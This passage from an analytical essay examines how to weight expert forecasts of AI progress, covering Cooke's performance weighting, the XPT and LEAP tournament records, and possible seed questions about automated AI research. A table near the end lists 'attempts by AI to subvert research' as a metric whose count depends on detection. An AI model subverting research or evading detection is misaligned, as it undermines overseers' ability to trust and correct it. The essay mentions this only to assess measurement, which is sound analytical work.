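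In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the panel's shuffled versions. If the hypothesis were true, we would expect about 2.5 such panels, so 20 is far too many to be chance. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis might still hold in about a fifth of the panels, where the experts were all about equally good or equally bad.

They also argue, wrongly, that anyone who thinks equal weights are at least as good as performance weights must accept the random expert hypothesis, so that refuting it refutes equal weights too. Equal weights can do as well even when experts differ in lasting ways, because ten questions may measure the differences too poorly or the experts' errors may cancel out. Economists who combine forecasts have often found that a simple average does as well as weights estimated from past performance. The shuffling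 test shows that experts do differ in lasting ways, but only out-of-sample tests can show that weighting by those differences helps.

### The case against

Discussion might remove most of the differences between participants that performance weights rely on. Hemming and colleagues examined this with data from an IDEA study. Its 58 participants worked by email in eight randomly assigned groups and predicted 13 results of monitoring on the Great Barrier Reef. Even after discussion, only 23 of the 58 passed the calibration test.

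| Method | Median combined score of the eight groups |
|---|---|
| Averaged quantiles | 0.14 |
| Equally weighted distributions | 0.41 |
| Performance weights, the same for every question | 0.50 |
| Performance weights, varying by question | 0.60 |

Both performance-weighted rows use the cutoff that gave the best score. As in Cooke's panels, most of the improvement came from averaging distributions instead of quantiles. Performance weights then made the forecasts more informative and left the median statistical accuracy unchanged at 0.36. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and stress that another study might not find it. They tested only in-sample, so the true gain is probably smaller.

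Their data show that one or two questions can greatly affect the results. For two of the 13 questions, some of the true answers were zero, but the scoring method required the researchers to replace the experts' zeros with tiny positive numbers, so a true zero counted as a surprise even for an expert who had predicted it. When the researchers changed the true zeros to 0.000011, the median statistical accuracy rose above 0.53 for every method except averaged quantiles.

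The weights can be just as fragile. The ice-sheet study had 16 seed questions, more than most studies. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for 20 of its experts using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 across the sets. So leaving out a different three questions could take an expert from having no influence to determining the whole forecast. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method but does not validate the weights in any one study.

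Seed questions also take time to write. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the reef that new data would answer within three to six months, although the reef is closely monitored. They also found the standard software hard to use. They leave decision-makers to judge whether the benefit justifies the effort. They mention two studies of the Great Lakes whose authors thought it did, because the fisheries were valuable and there was a risk of lawsuits. Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the work in an elicitation is writing clear questions, which analysts should do whether or not they score anyone.

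Another reason for caution is that the method's advocates did much of the testing. Cooke co-wrote both of the large recent studies, and Thomas Mazzuchi, a co-author of the 49-panel study, also worked on Eggstaff's. The analyses that found no significant advantage came from outsiders, Clemen and then Lin and Cheng. But those analyses used the one-at-a-time procedure, and Lin and Cheng's code had apparent errors, so being more independent doesn't by itself make them better evidence. Cooke has put the data online, and a rerun of the 49 panels by people with no stake in the result would be more useful than another study from the same group.

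Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has a more basic objection, which applies to equal weights too. He argues that analysts shouldn't combine forecasts from experts who hold different causal models of what they are forecasting. Suppose Jonas thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back automated AI research until the 2040s, and Keiko thinks better algorithms will make the shortage irrelevant by 2030. An average of their forecasts would match neither view. It would also hide that limits on computing power would work well if Jonas is right and badly if Keiko is. Morgan would have the analyst work out the decision separately under each expert's view, and not combine the forecasts if those views lead to different choices.

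Colson and Cooke point out that a model or a decision often needs a single distribution. Averaging the experts' distributions keeps both possibilities visible, with one peak around 2030 and another in the 2040s, whereas averaging their quantiles could put the median in the late 2030s with a narrow range around it. But performance weights could remove one of the peaks. If Keiko did poorly on ten questions about benchmark scores, her theory would drop out of the forecast, even though the questions might have had nothing to do with it. Morgan's advice seems right whenever experts can say which mechanism they disagree about. The combined forecast is still a useful summary, as long as the analyst publishes the individual forecasts with it.

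### What carries over to forecasts about AI

Most of the 49 panels dealt with subjects such as nitrogen in Chesapeake Bay, cast-iron gas pipes, sheep disease and volcanoes. Specialists in these fields share established methods and have measurements to learn from. A few panels covered subjects closer to AI forecasting, including geopolitics, political violence and food prices after Brexit.

Even in those panels, cross-validation used performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others, which the same people had answered in the same study and format. None of these tests checked whether a good score predicts accuracy about an event decades away. Hemming and colleagues say it would be useful to know how much seed and target questions can differ before the scores stop being informative. The difference could be large for a milestone such as the automated AI researcher.

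The advantage of averaging distributions is more likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend on seed questions. Overconfidence probably carries over too, because the shuffling test suggests that it is partly a habit. A researcher whose 90% ranges miss half of next year's benchmark results is unlikely to give trustworthy ranges for 2040, which is a good reason to give such people less weight.

Using the scores to select only one or two experts is much harder to justify. On test questions that closely resembled the training questions, performance weights produced much narrower ranges with a little less calibration. If the scores are less relevant to long-range forecasts, the loss of calibration will be greater but the ranges will be just as narrow. A planner might then see a 90% range of 2028 to 2040 where equal weights would have given 2027 to 2070, and stop preparing for automation after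 2040 because of how experts scored on a dozen questions about other subjects. An analyst who uses performance weights for forecasts of automated AI research should therefore set a lenient cutoff and publish the equally weighted distribution alongside the weighted one.

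## Whether anyone's record on AI progress marks them out as reliable

Performance weights help most when a panel includes at least one well-calibrated expert. An analyst can start looking for such people in AI without running a new study, because researchers, superforecasters and online crowds have published forecasts of AI progress since at least 2021, and many of the outcomes are now known. Most of the large errors were underestimates of how fast AI would improve.

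### The case for proven forecasters

Superforecasters have already passed the kind of test that Cooke wants experts to take. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the American intelligence forecasting tournament that also produced the IDEA protocol. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The paper cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, so luck is unlikely to explain their success. They also have less at stake than a company executive whose investors hope AI research will be automated soon.

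Large crowds also forecast well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

But habits that work in geopolitics may fail for AI. Most wars that people worry about in a given month don't start, so a forecaster who leans towards the status quo will usually do well. AI benchmark scores, however, rarely stay the same for a year. Alexander wants researchers to study how AI systems' forecasting success declines as questions become less conventional, and human forecasters need the same study.

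In an early test in 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from the platform Hypermind. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. A year later, the true scores were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt (2023) admits in *AI forecasting two years in* that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress, so he registered his own forecasts for the following year.

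Sarma and colleagues report that in the second year, Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers had improved since the first year, but superforecasters were still too low, and those on Hypermind missed by the widest margins. Two benchmarks are a very small test, but the people with the best general records seem to have adjusted least, even though everyone had been able to see how badly the first forecasts had missed.

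### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over about five months, they forecast 172 quantities and events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The Institute offered incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 outcomes were known.

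The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
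| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we read each figure as the chance a group gave to a result at least this good, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions, because results would beat its expectations about as often as they fell short. On four independent questions, such a group would average 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25. The questions weren't independent, since the same advances in language models raised all four results, so averages this low are more likely than those odds suggest. Even so, bad luck might explain the experts' figures, but it is hard to explain the superforecasters' that way.

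Domain experts' advantage over superforecasters disappears outside AI. Both groups expected green technology to improve much faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters thought $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

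The AI and climate technology forecasts presumably came from different experts, but the results suggest that specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen, so someone who tested them only on the AI questions would have mistaken the tendency for skill.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored much lower, 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

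Averaging forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did no better than mechanical rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The median may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

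The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The comparison also covers every subject, so it doesn't prove that a trend line would have predicted the AI results. It does set a minimum standard for claims of expertise, because if people can't predict better than a line through past data, that is a reason to use the line instead.

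### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to identify whose long-run forecasts to believe. They compared participants' accuracy with the participants' estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant.

This shows that accurate forecasters held much the same views as everyone else. They may still be better at long-run questions, but nobody can score an estimate for 2100 yet. If their views on milestone dates were also similar to everyone else's, giving them more weight would hardly move the middle of the combined forecast, though it could still widen or narrow the range.

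People's accuracy on AI progress may be more closely linked to their forecasts of milestone dates than to their forecasts of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how powerful AI systems would behave and how governments would respond, so two people who agree about the pace of progress can give risk estimates that differ a hundredfold. The date of an automated AI researcher depends much more directly on the pace of progress, and someone who saw the Olympiad gold medal coming probably expects an earlier date than someone who gave it a 2% chance. The XPT's accuracy scores also combined AI questions with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, which would hide a link that held only for the AI questions.

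Noise also makes a real relationship look smaller. If lasting skill accounted for only a fifth of the variation in people's scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as about 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.13. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 can't be distinguished from zero. The result therefore rules out a strong relationship between accuracy and views on risk, but not a modest one.

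More of the questions resolve in 2030, testing forecasts made about eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If it happened, it would hurt the superforecasters' record much more than the experts', though a single question decided by one person's opinion should carry little weight.

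### LEAP's forecasts and what happened next

The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better suited to finding reliable individuals. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The monthly surveys began in June 2025 and will run for three years, according to a summary attached to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote out their reasons. For many quantities they give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so the Institute will eventually be able to check each person's calibration over dozens of questions.

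The panel's first results give little reason to trust one profession's forecasts over another's. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts or expected slightly less progress. Individuals still differed, and Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in forecasts to differences between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty.

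Two of the early forecasts already look much too cautious. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier in September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, and a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. AI solved one in 2026. If the chance were the same each year, the 60% forecast would imply about a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2026.

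The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and development. Participants forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

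The miss is less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader commented under the Institute's post that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The median expert therefore expected the best score to rise from one problem to two in 2026, and it rose to five.

A score of 33% on 15 problems is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The Institute will also use the best score reached, which favours lucky results because many models get a try. The lower end of that range is about what the median expert expected for the end of 2026, so that forecast was probably too low even after allowing for luck. The score is weaker evidence that the 2030 forecast was wrong by five years. A quarter of the superforecasters were less cautious and expected at least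 60% by 2030.

In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Institute asked about METR's 80% time horizons. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast a best figure of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

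A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 between late April and the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had measured for 50% horizons from 2019 to 2025. The panel seems to have extrapolated this long-run trend, although the recent one was steeper. A doubling every four months, the rate Kokotajlo was using by then, would have given 6.4 hours.

The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about one and a quarter doublings, or roughly nine months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, but the median expert allowed three to four years. The superforecasters said 2028, which is much closer to the old trend. Unlike in the XPT, they expected faster progress than the experts did.

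The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that agreement comes before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't gives a 40% chance by 2050 and puts the even-odds year in the late 2050s.

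The Institute also repeated a question about how important AI will have become by 2040, on a ten-point scale where each step is a larger class of technology. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts. Superforecasters learned from events and ended up about where the experts had started, so an analyst who listened to the experts in 2025 would have reached the same view nine months earlier.

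Unlike the XPT, LEAP could follow individuals through many AI questions. In its account of the fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute said it looked forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters and seeing what else they believed. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the tenth wave from June and July 2026, presents groups' views on health, growth and life satisfaction but does not rank members by accuracy. A ranking from the panel's first year would rest on few resolved questions anyway.

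### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The record looks better among people who follow AI closely and expect it to change the world soon. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Nearly three-quarters of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030. Participants could add an 80% range to each answer, and about a third did.

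| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
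| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the forecasters' 80% ranges contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. Cooke's experts rarely come close to this. But everyone forecast the same five results, so the figure would have been quite different if one or two had surprised people. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld result upward from 66.3% after publication.

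The FrontierMath forecast was excellent partly because of timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median answer was roughly 30% too low before the announcement and 10% too high after it. The combined forecast was right because these errors partly cancelled, and respondents' accuracy probably depended more on when they answered than on their skill.

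The participants were also less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, although they were among the groups most optimistic about AI. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% each time. Automated AI research is even less like a benchmark than revenue or these ratings.

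The survey also tested whether people who expect HLMI soon are better forecasters. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate on the benchmarks related to AI research. The group with later dates did very slightly better (p = 0.39). As Epoch AI explains, someone who expects rapid benchmark gains can still give a late date because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for multi-decade timelines largely on these grounds, while Lifland's date is much earlier. The two could still make the same forecast for every benchmark score next year, and they would then do equally well on seed questions about those scores.

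Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027* is a record of the most bullish forecasters, who expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. They estimated that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged over categories to get this figure because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have made up nearly half of the result. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on schedule, but the gaps between the leading American companies were at most two months, instead of the three to nine months in the scenario.

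So a group that was too optimistic in 2025 underestimated progress in 2026, when METR reported an acceleration that the group's model had made very unlikely. Professional forecasters had been more cautious from the start. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) reports that three of them, from the company FutureSearch, together gave a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder. The scenario's own forecasters gave 2027 or 2028 using the same method, and it is too early to tell which forecast was closer.

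Kokotajlo has the best claim to a long individual record. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the following five years. Nardo finds that its technical predictions held up well, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of his predictions about society failed, such as a big surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* has had a similar failure with its prediction that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

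Kokotajlo's scenario predicted five years of technical progress well, which is impressive for a weekend's work. But people remember it because it came true, and others who wrote confident scenarios in 2021 and were wrong don't get the same attention. To avoid this selection bias, an analyst would want to choose forecasters before checking their predictions. Kokotajlo also told a single story without probabilities, so his record can show that he foresaw the direction of progress, but not that he can judge how uncertain to be.

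Ajeya Cotra's forecasts come closer to passing such a test, because she came third of the 421 in the AI Digest survey and then made new predictions. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In February, she abandoned that forecast and guessed more than 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's set at least once. METR's November figure was much closer to 24 hours, so her first forecast now looks better than the revision, although the newer tasks were harder.

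### Scoring ESPAI's task forecasts

The AI researchers who answered ESPAI in 2023 have a record too, although most of their dates are still in the future. The clearest case is solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, the task they expected to take longest. Grace and colleagues reported the forecast as 27 years, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem after about three. Whether this counts could be questioned, depending on how much mathematicians helped, because ESPAI's questions are about what machines can do. But even if AI needed several more years to do it alone, the forecast would still be far too late.

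The mathematics result was part of a broader advance. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, after the best systems had all failed the hardest problem at the previous year's contest, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By then AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs.

Forecasts about tasks within AI research are harder to score. ESPAI's respondents thought AI would probably be able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. RE-Bench includes a fine-tuning problem, and by the end of 2025 the best AI system averaged 1.13 on five of the benchmark's seven problems, where 1 is the level set by human experts. This suggests that AI could do the task earlier than forecast, but RE-Bench provides starting code, while ESPAI's version starts from a one-sentence instruction.

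The 50% date in ESPAI for running a study and writing the paper was 2042. The automated paper that passed review at a conference workshop came close to that standard about 16 years early, but didn't meet it because the ESPAI question requires a paper that the main conference could accept. The date for replicating a published study was 2035, and to test whether AI can do this, an analyst would have to run the reproducibility contest that the question describes.

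These cases don't show that the dates ESPAI's respondents gave were nearly always too late. If a task was forecast for 2042, we can tell in 2026 that it has come early, but we can't tell that it is late for another 16 years. Any list of resolved tasks whose forecast dates are still in the future will therefore contain only early arrivals, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A single early arrival is also compatible with good calibration. Someone who gives a task a 50% chance of being achieved within 27 years, with the same chance each year, implies about a 7% chance within three years, so even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a task achieved that early.

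To test the respondents fairly, an analyst would add up the probabilities that their curves gave for AI being able to do each of the 39 tasks by the end of 2026. The total is the number of tasks they expected AI to be able to do by then, and the analyst would compare it with the number AI can do. If the curves implied six and AI could do 15, the group underestimated the pace of progress. The analyst would have to judge each task against its exact definition, including the robotics tasks, where progress may have been slower than expected.

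### Individual errors or shared ones

Giving some forecasters more weight than others can correct errors that only some of them make, but it gains little when every group is wrong in the same direction. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts were both too low on the four AI outcomes. In LEAP, the medians for the end of 2026 from experts, superforecasters and the public all fell between 3 and 3.5 hours. Forecasters have even misjudged AI's ability to forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a year earlier he had doubted whether language models were the right tool for forecasting, and that he now thinks they are close to top human performance.

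But individuals within the groups differed a lot, and some were not surprised. Weighting forecasters by past performance could identify these people and reduce the group's shared error, if the differences between forecasters persist. Suppose 20 forecasters predict a time horizon. Their average is half the true value, or one doubling too low, and their forecasts have a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of 20 such forecasts is typically 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.93 doublings, above the average, so the best forecaster is almost exactly right.

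How well that person does on the next question depends on why they were right. If the differences between forecasters are entirely lasting, the same person will again come within about 5% of the truth. If the differences are luck, the person's next forecast will be half the true value, like everyone else's. If 30% of the variation is lasting, we should expect a forecast of about 61% of the true value, roughly a fifth higher than the group average. Cooke's shuffling test suggests that some of the variation in calibration is lasting in other fields. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI forecasters' errors over several years, though the case for weighting them depends on it.

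The XPT's AI questions are a poor way to identify the most reliable forecaster. All four outcomes were higher than expected, so scoring people on them would favor whoever gave the highest forecasts. Some of those people understood language models, but others presumably give high numbers for any technology. The 2025 results separate the two groups better, because progress beat the median forecast on Cybench but fell short of it on SWE-Bench Verified, and also fell short of *AI 2027*'s predictions on most measures. Someone who forecast well in both periods has shown more than a tendency to guess high.

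Forecasters within each community seem to have made mostly the same errors so far, and the differences between individuals may or may not last. An analyst therefore has some reason to include people who work closely with AI systems, since generalists were slower to notice how fast the systems were improving. But a few good years don't justify giving most of the weight to Kokotajlo, Cotra or any other individual. Being a superforecaster doesn't justify it either, though the LEAP superforecasters' date for the eight-hour horizon is a reason not to assume that generalists will always be too slow.

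Moving everyone's dates earlier, by an amount estimated from old forecasts, may correct a shared error that people have since stopped making. This correction would have worked for the XPT forecasts of 2022, but it would have worsened three benchmark medians in the AI Digest forecasts for 2025, which were on target or already too high. Forecasters read about their own mistakes. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents had already moved their HLMI date earlier.

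## Whether suitable seed questions exist for automated AI research

To weight AI researchers by tested performance, an analyst needs at least 15 questions that resemble the main forecasting question and that nobody on the panel can already answer. In the Great Lakes study, experts could forecast fish catch figures that government agencies were about to publish. The closest equivalents in AI are figures on how much research AI systems already do, but the companies that hold these figures also employ many of the best-qualified experts, who may already know the answers.

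### What a seed question has to do

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field and has an answer they don't know and can't look up. Someone must be able to establish the answer by a set date, under a rule fixed in advance. The question should also require the same kind of judgement as the target question. Hanea and Nane warn against questions that only test memory. They want questions that make experts combine several uncertainties, as they would for the target, and a balanced set when the target spans several disciplines. Automated AI research covers everything from choosing a question to writing up the results, so seed questions about coding benchmarks alone would test only part of what a forecaster needs to understand.

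Resolution rules can change what a question tests. The set of problems in LiveCodeBench Pro changes over time, and the Forecasting Research Institute counts the best score reached on any version. Its question can therefore only resolve at 33% or higher, even if later problems are much harder. Outcomes can also depend on which scores companies report. Epoch AI thinks many forecasters were too low on the security benchmark Cybench partly because they expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores. Those forecasters may have judged AI's abilities correctly but still been wrong about what companies would publish.

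Seed questions can ask about unpublished present facts or about the next 6 to 18 months. A question about the present, such as the result of a finished but unpublished experiment, can be scored within weeks. It mostly tests whether experts know how uncertain to be about the current state of the field. A question about the future also tests whether they can anticipate change, which is closer to forecasting a milestone, but the analyst has to wait longer to score it. Eighteen months may be too long, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Questions about the present also need more supervision, and Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator present, at least by video call, while experts answer them.

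### Measurements made outside the laboratories

METR's time horizons are an obvious candidate for seed questions, because METR publishes them and few people know a new model's result beforehand. But they are hard to measure precisely. David Rein of METR warned that the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and that even an enlarged set was nearly saturated by early 2026.

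METR has since added longer tasks, so the question "what will the longest time horizon be in December?" could have two answers, depending on which set of tasks is used. An analyst should specify the set and ask for METR's published central estimate. Experts would then have to allow for measurement error as well as uncertainty about the models, so the question would test their knowledge of AI less directly.

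Time horizons are also measured mainly on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. Someone could therefore predict time horizons well and still misjudge when AI will choose good research questions.

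Analysts could base better seed questions on METR's tests of judgement. They could ask how many of the next 20 AI-designed evaluations METR's staff will find useful, after the staff found none useful in November. They could also ask how close models will come to people at grading philosophical arguments, another task on which models fell short. Only METR's staff would know the answers early. The raters' standards might change between rounds, so METR should mix in evaluations designed by people and not tell the raters which are which.

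Trials that measure how much AI speeds up its users also provide unpublished results for experts to forecast. METR found that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers, while newer data suggest more recent models speed them up. METR now considers that trial method unreliable, partly because developers who expected AI to help declined to take part or withheld tasks. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures how much they get done.

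A newer design avoids some of these problems. On November 30, 2026, METR described a pilot in which all participants worked on the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster, with eight hours of active human time. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Experts could forecast how much faster one group's scripts would run than the other's before the results of a full trial of this kind were published. This would be close to an ideal seed question because the task comes from AI research, the answer is a number, and only the trial's staff would know it at that point.

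In a similar exercise in biology, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with molecular biology (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The main drawback of this approach for AI research is that researchers run too few such trials to provide 15 seed questions.

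Seed questions could also ask about gains in compute efficiency, which Chan and colleagues define in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* as the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Outside researchers can estimate some of these gains from existing data, but the estimates can depend on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called LSTMs at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. An expert's answer could therefore be right at one scale and off by a factor of four at another, so the question would have to specify the scale. Employees of leading companies also know about unpublished improvements, which is a reason to ask only about openly published models.

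### Figures held by the laboratories

OpenAI estimates how many delegated research tasks its agents complete unaided, which is a closer measure of automated AI research than any benchmark. But OpenAI's staff may know the next figures before anyone else, and outsiders would also have to predict which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

Estimates of how much AI has accelerated research are even harder to use in seed questions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from roughly twice the earlier pace to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. A seed question needs a single answer, but the answer here depends on which reasonable method is used. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain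 how to combine it.

Access to confidential information doesn't always settle whether an event has happened. METR saw a confidential version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A question about whether a company has crossed such a threshold would need a named judge as well as a definition.

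Laboratories also survey their staff. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In its own survey of AI's effect on people's work, METR (2026) asked how much value access to AI tools had added in March 2025 and around March 2026, and how much it would add in March 2027. An analyst could ask experts to predict the average answer when METR repeats the survey. Their predictions could be scored even if respondents misjudged their own productivity, but the experts would be forecasting opinions about AI, which may differ from its effects.

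Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, assessing how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive companies may consider it. The last column of this table contains assessments of five of them as seed questions.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Value as a seed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of AI's benefits | High | Low | Easy to resolve, but measures opinion |
| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Good if companies use the same categories |
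| Gains in compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Good if the question fixes the scale and method |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Close to research judgement, but subjective |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Poor, because the count depends on detection |

Seed questions about how researchers spend their time look especially useful. A rising share of time spent directing AI systems and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation, and few people could guess the figure from public benchmarks. Companies could also report how many researchers they employ and what share of research spending goes on computing power, which their personnel and finance departments presumably know. Both numbers can change for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a hiring freeze or a fall in chip prices.

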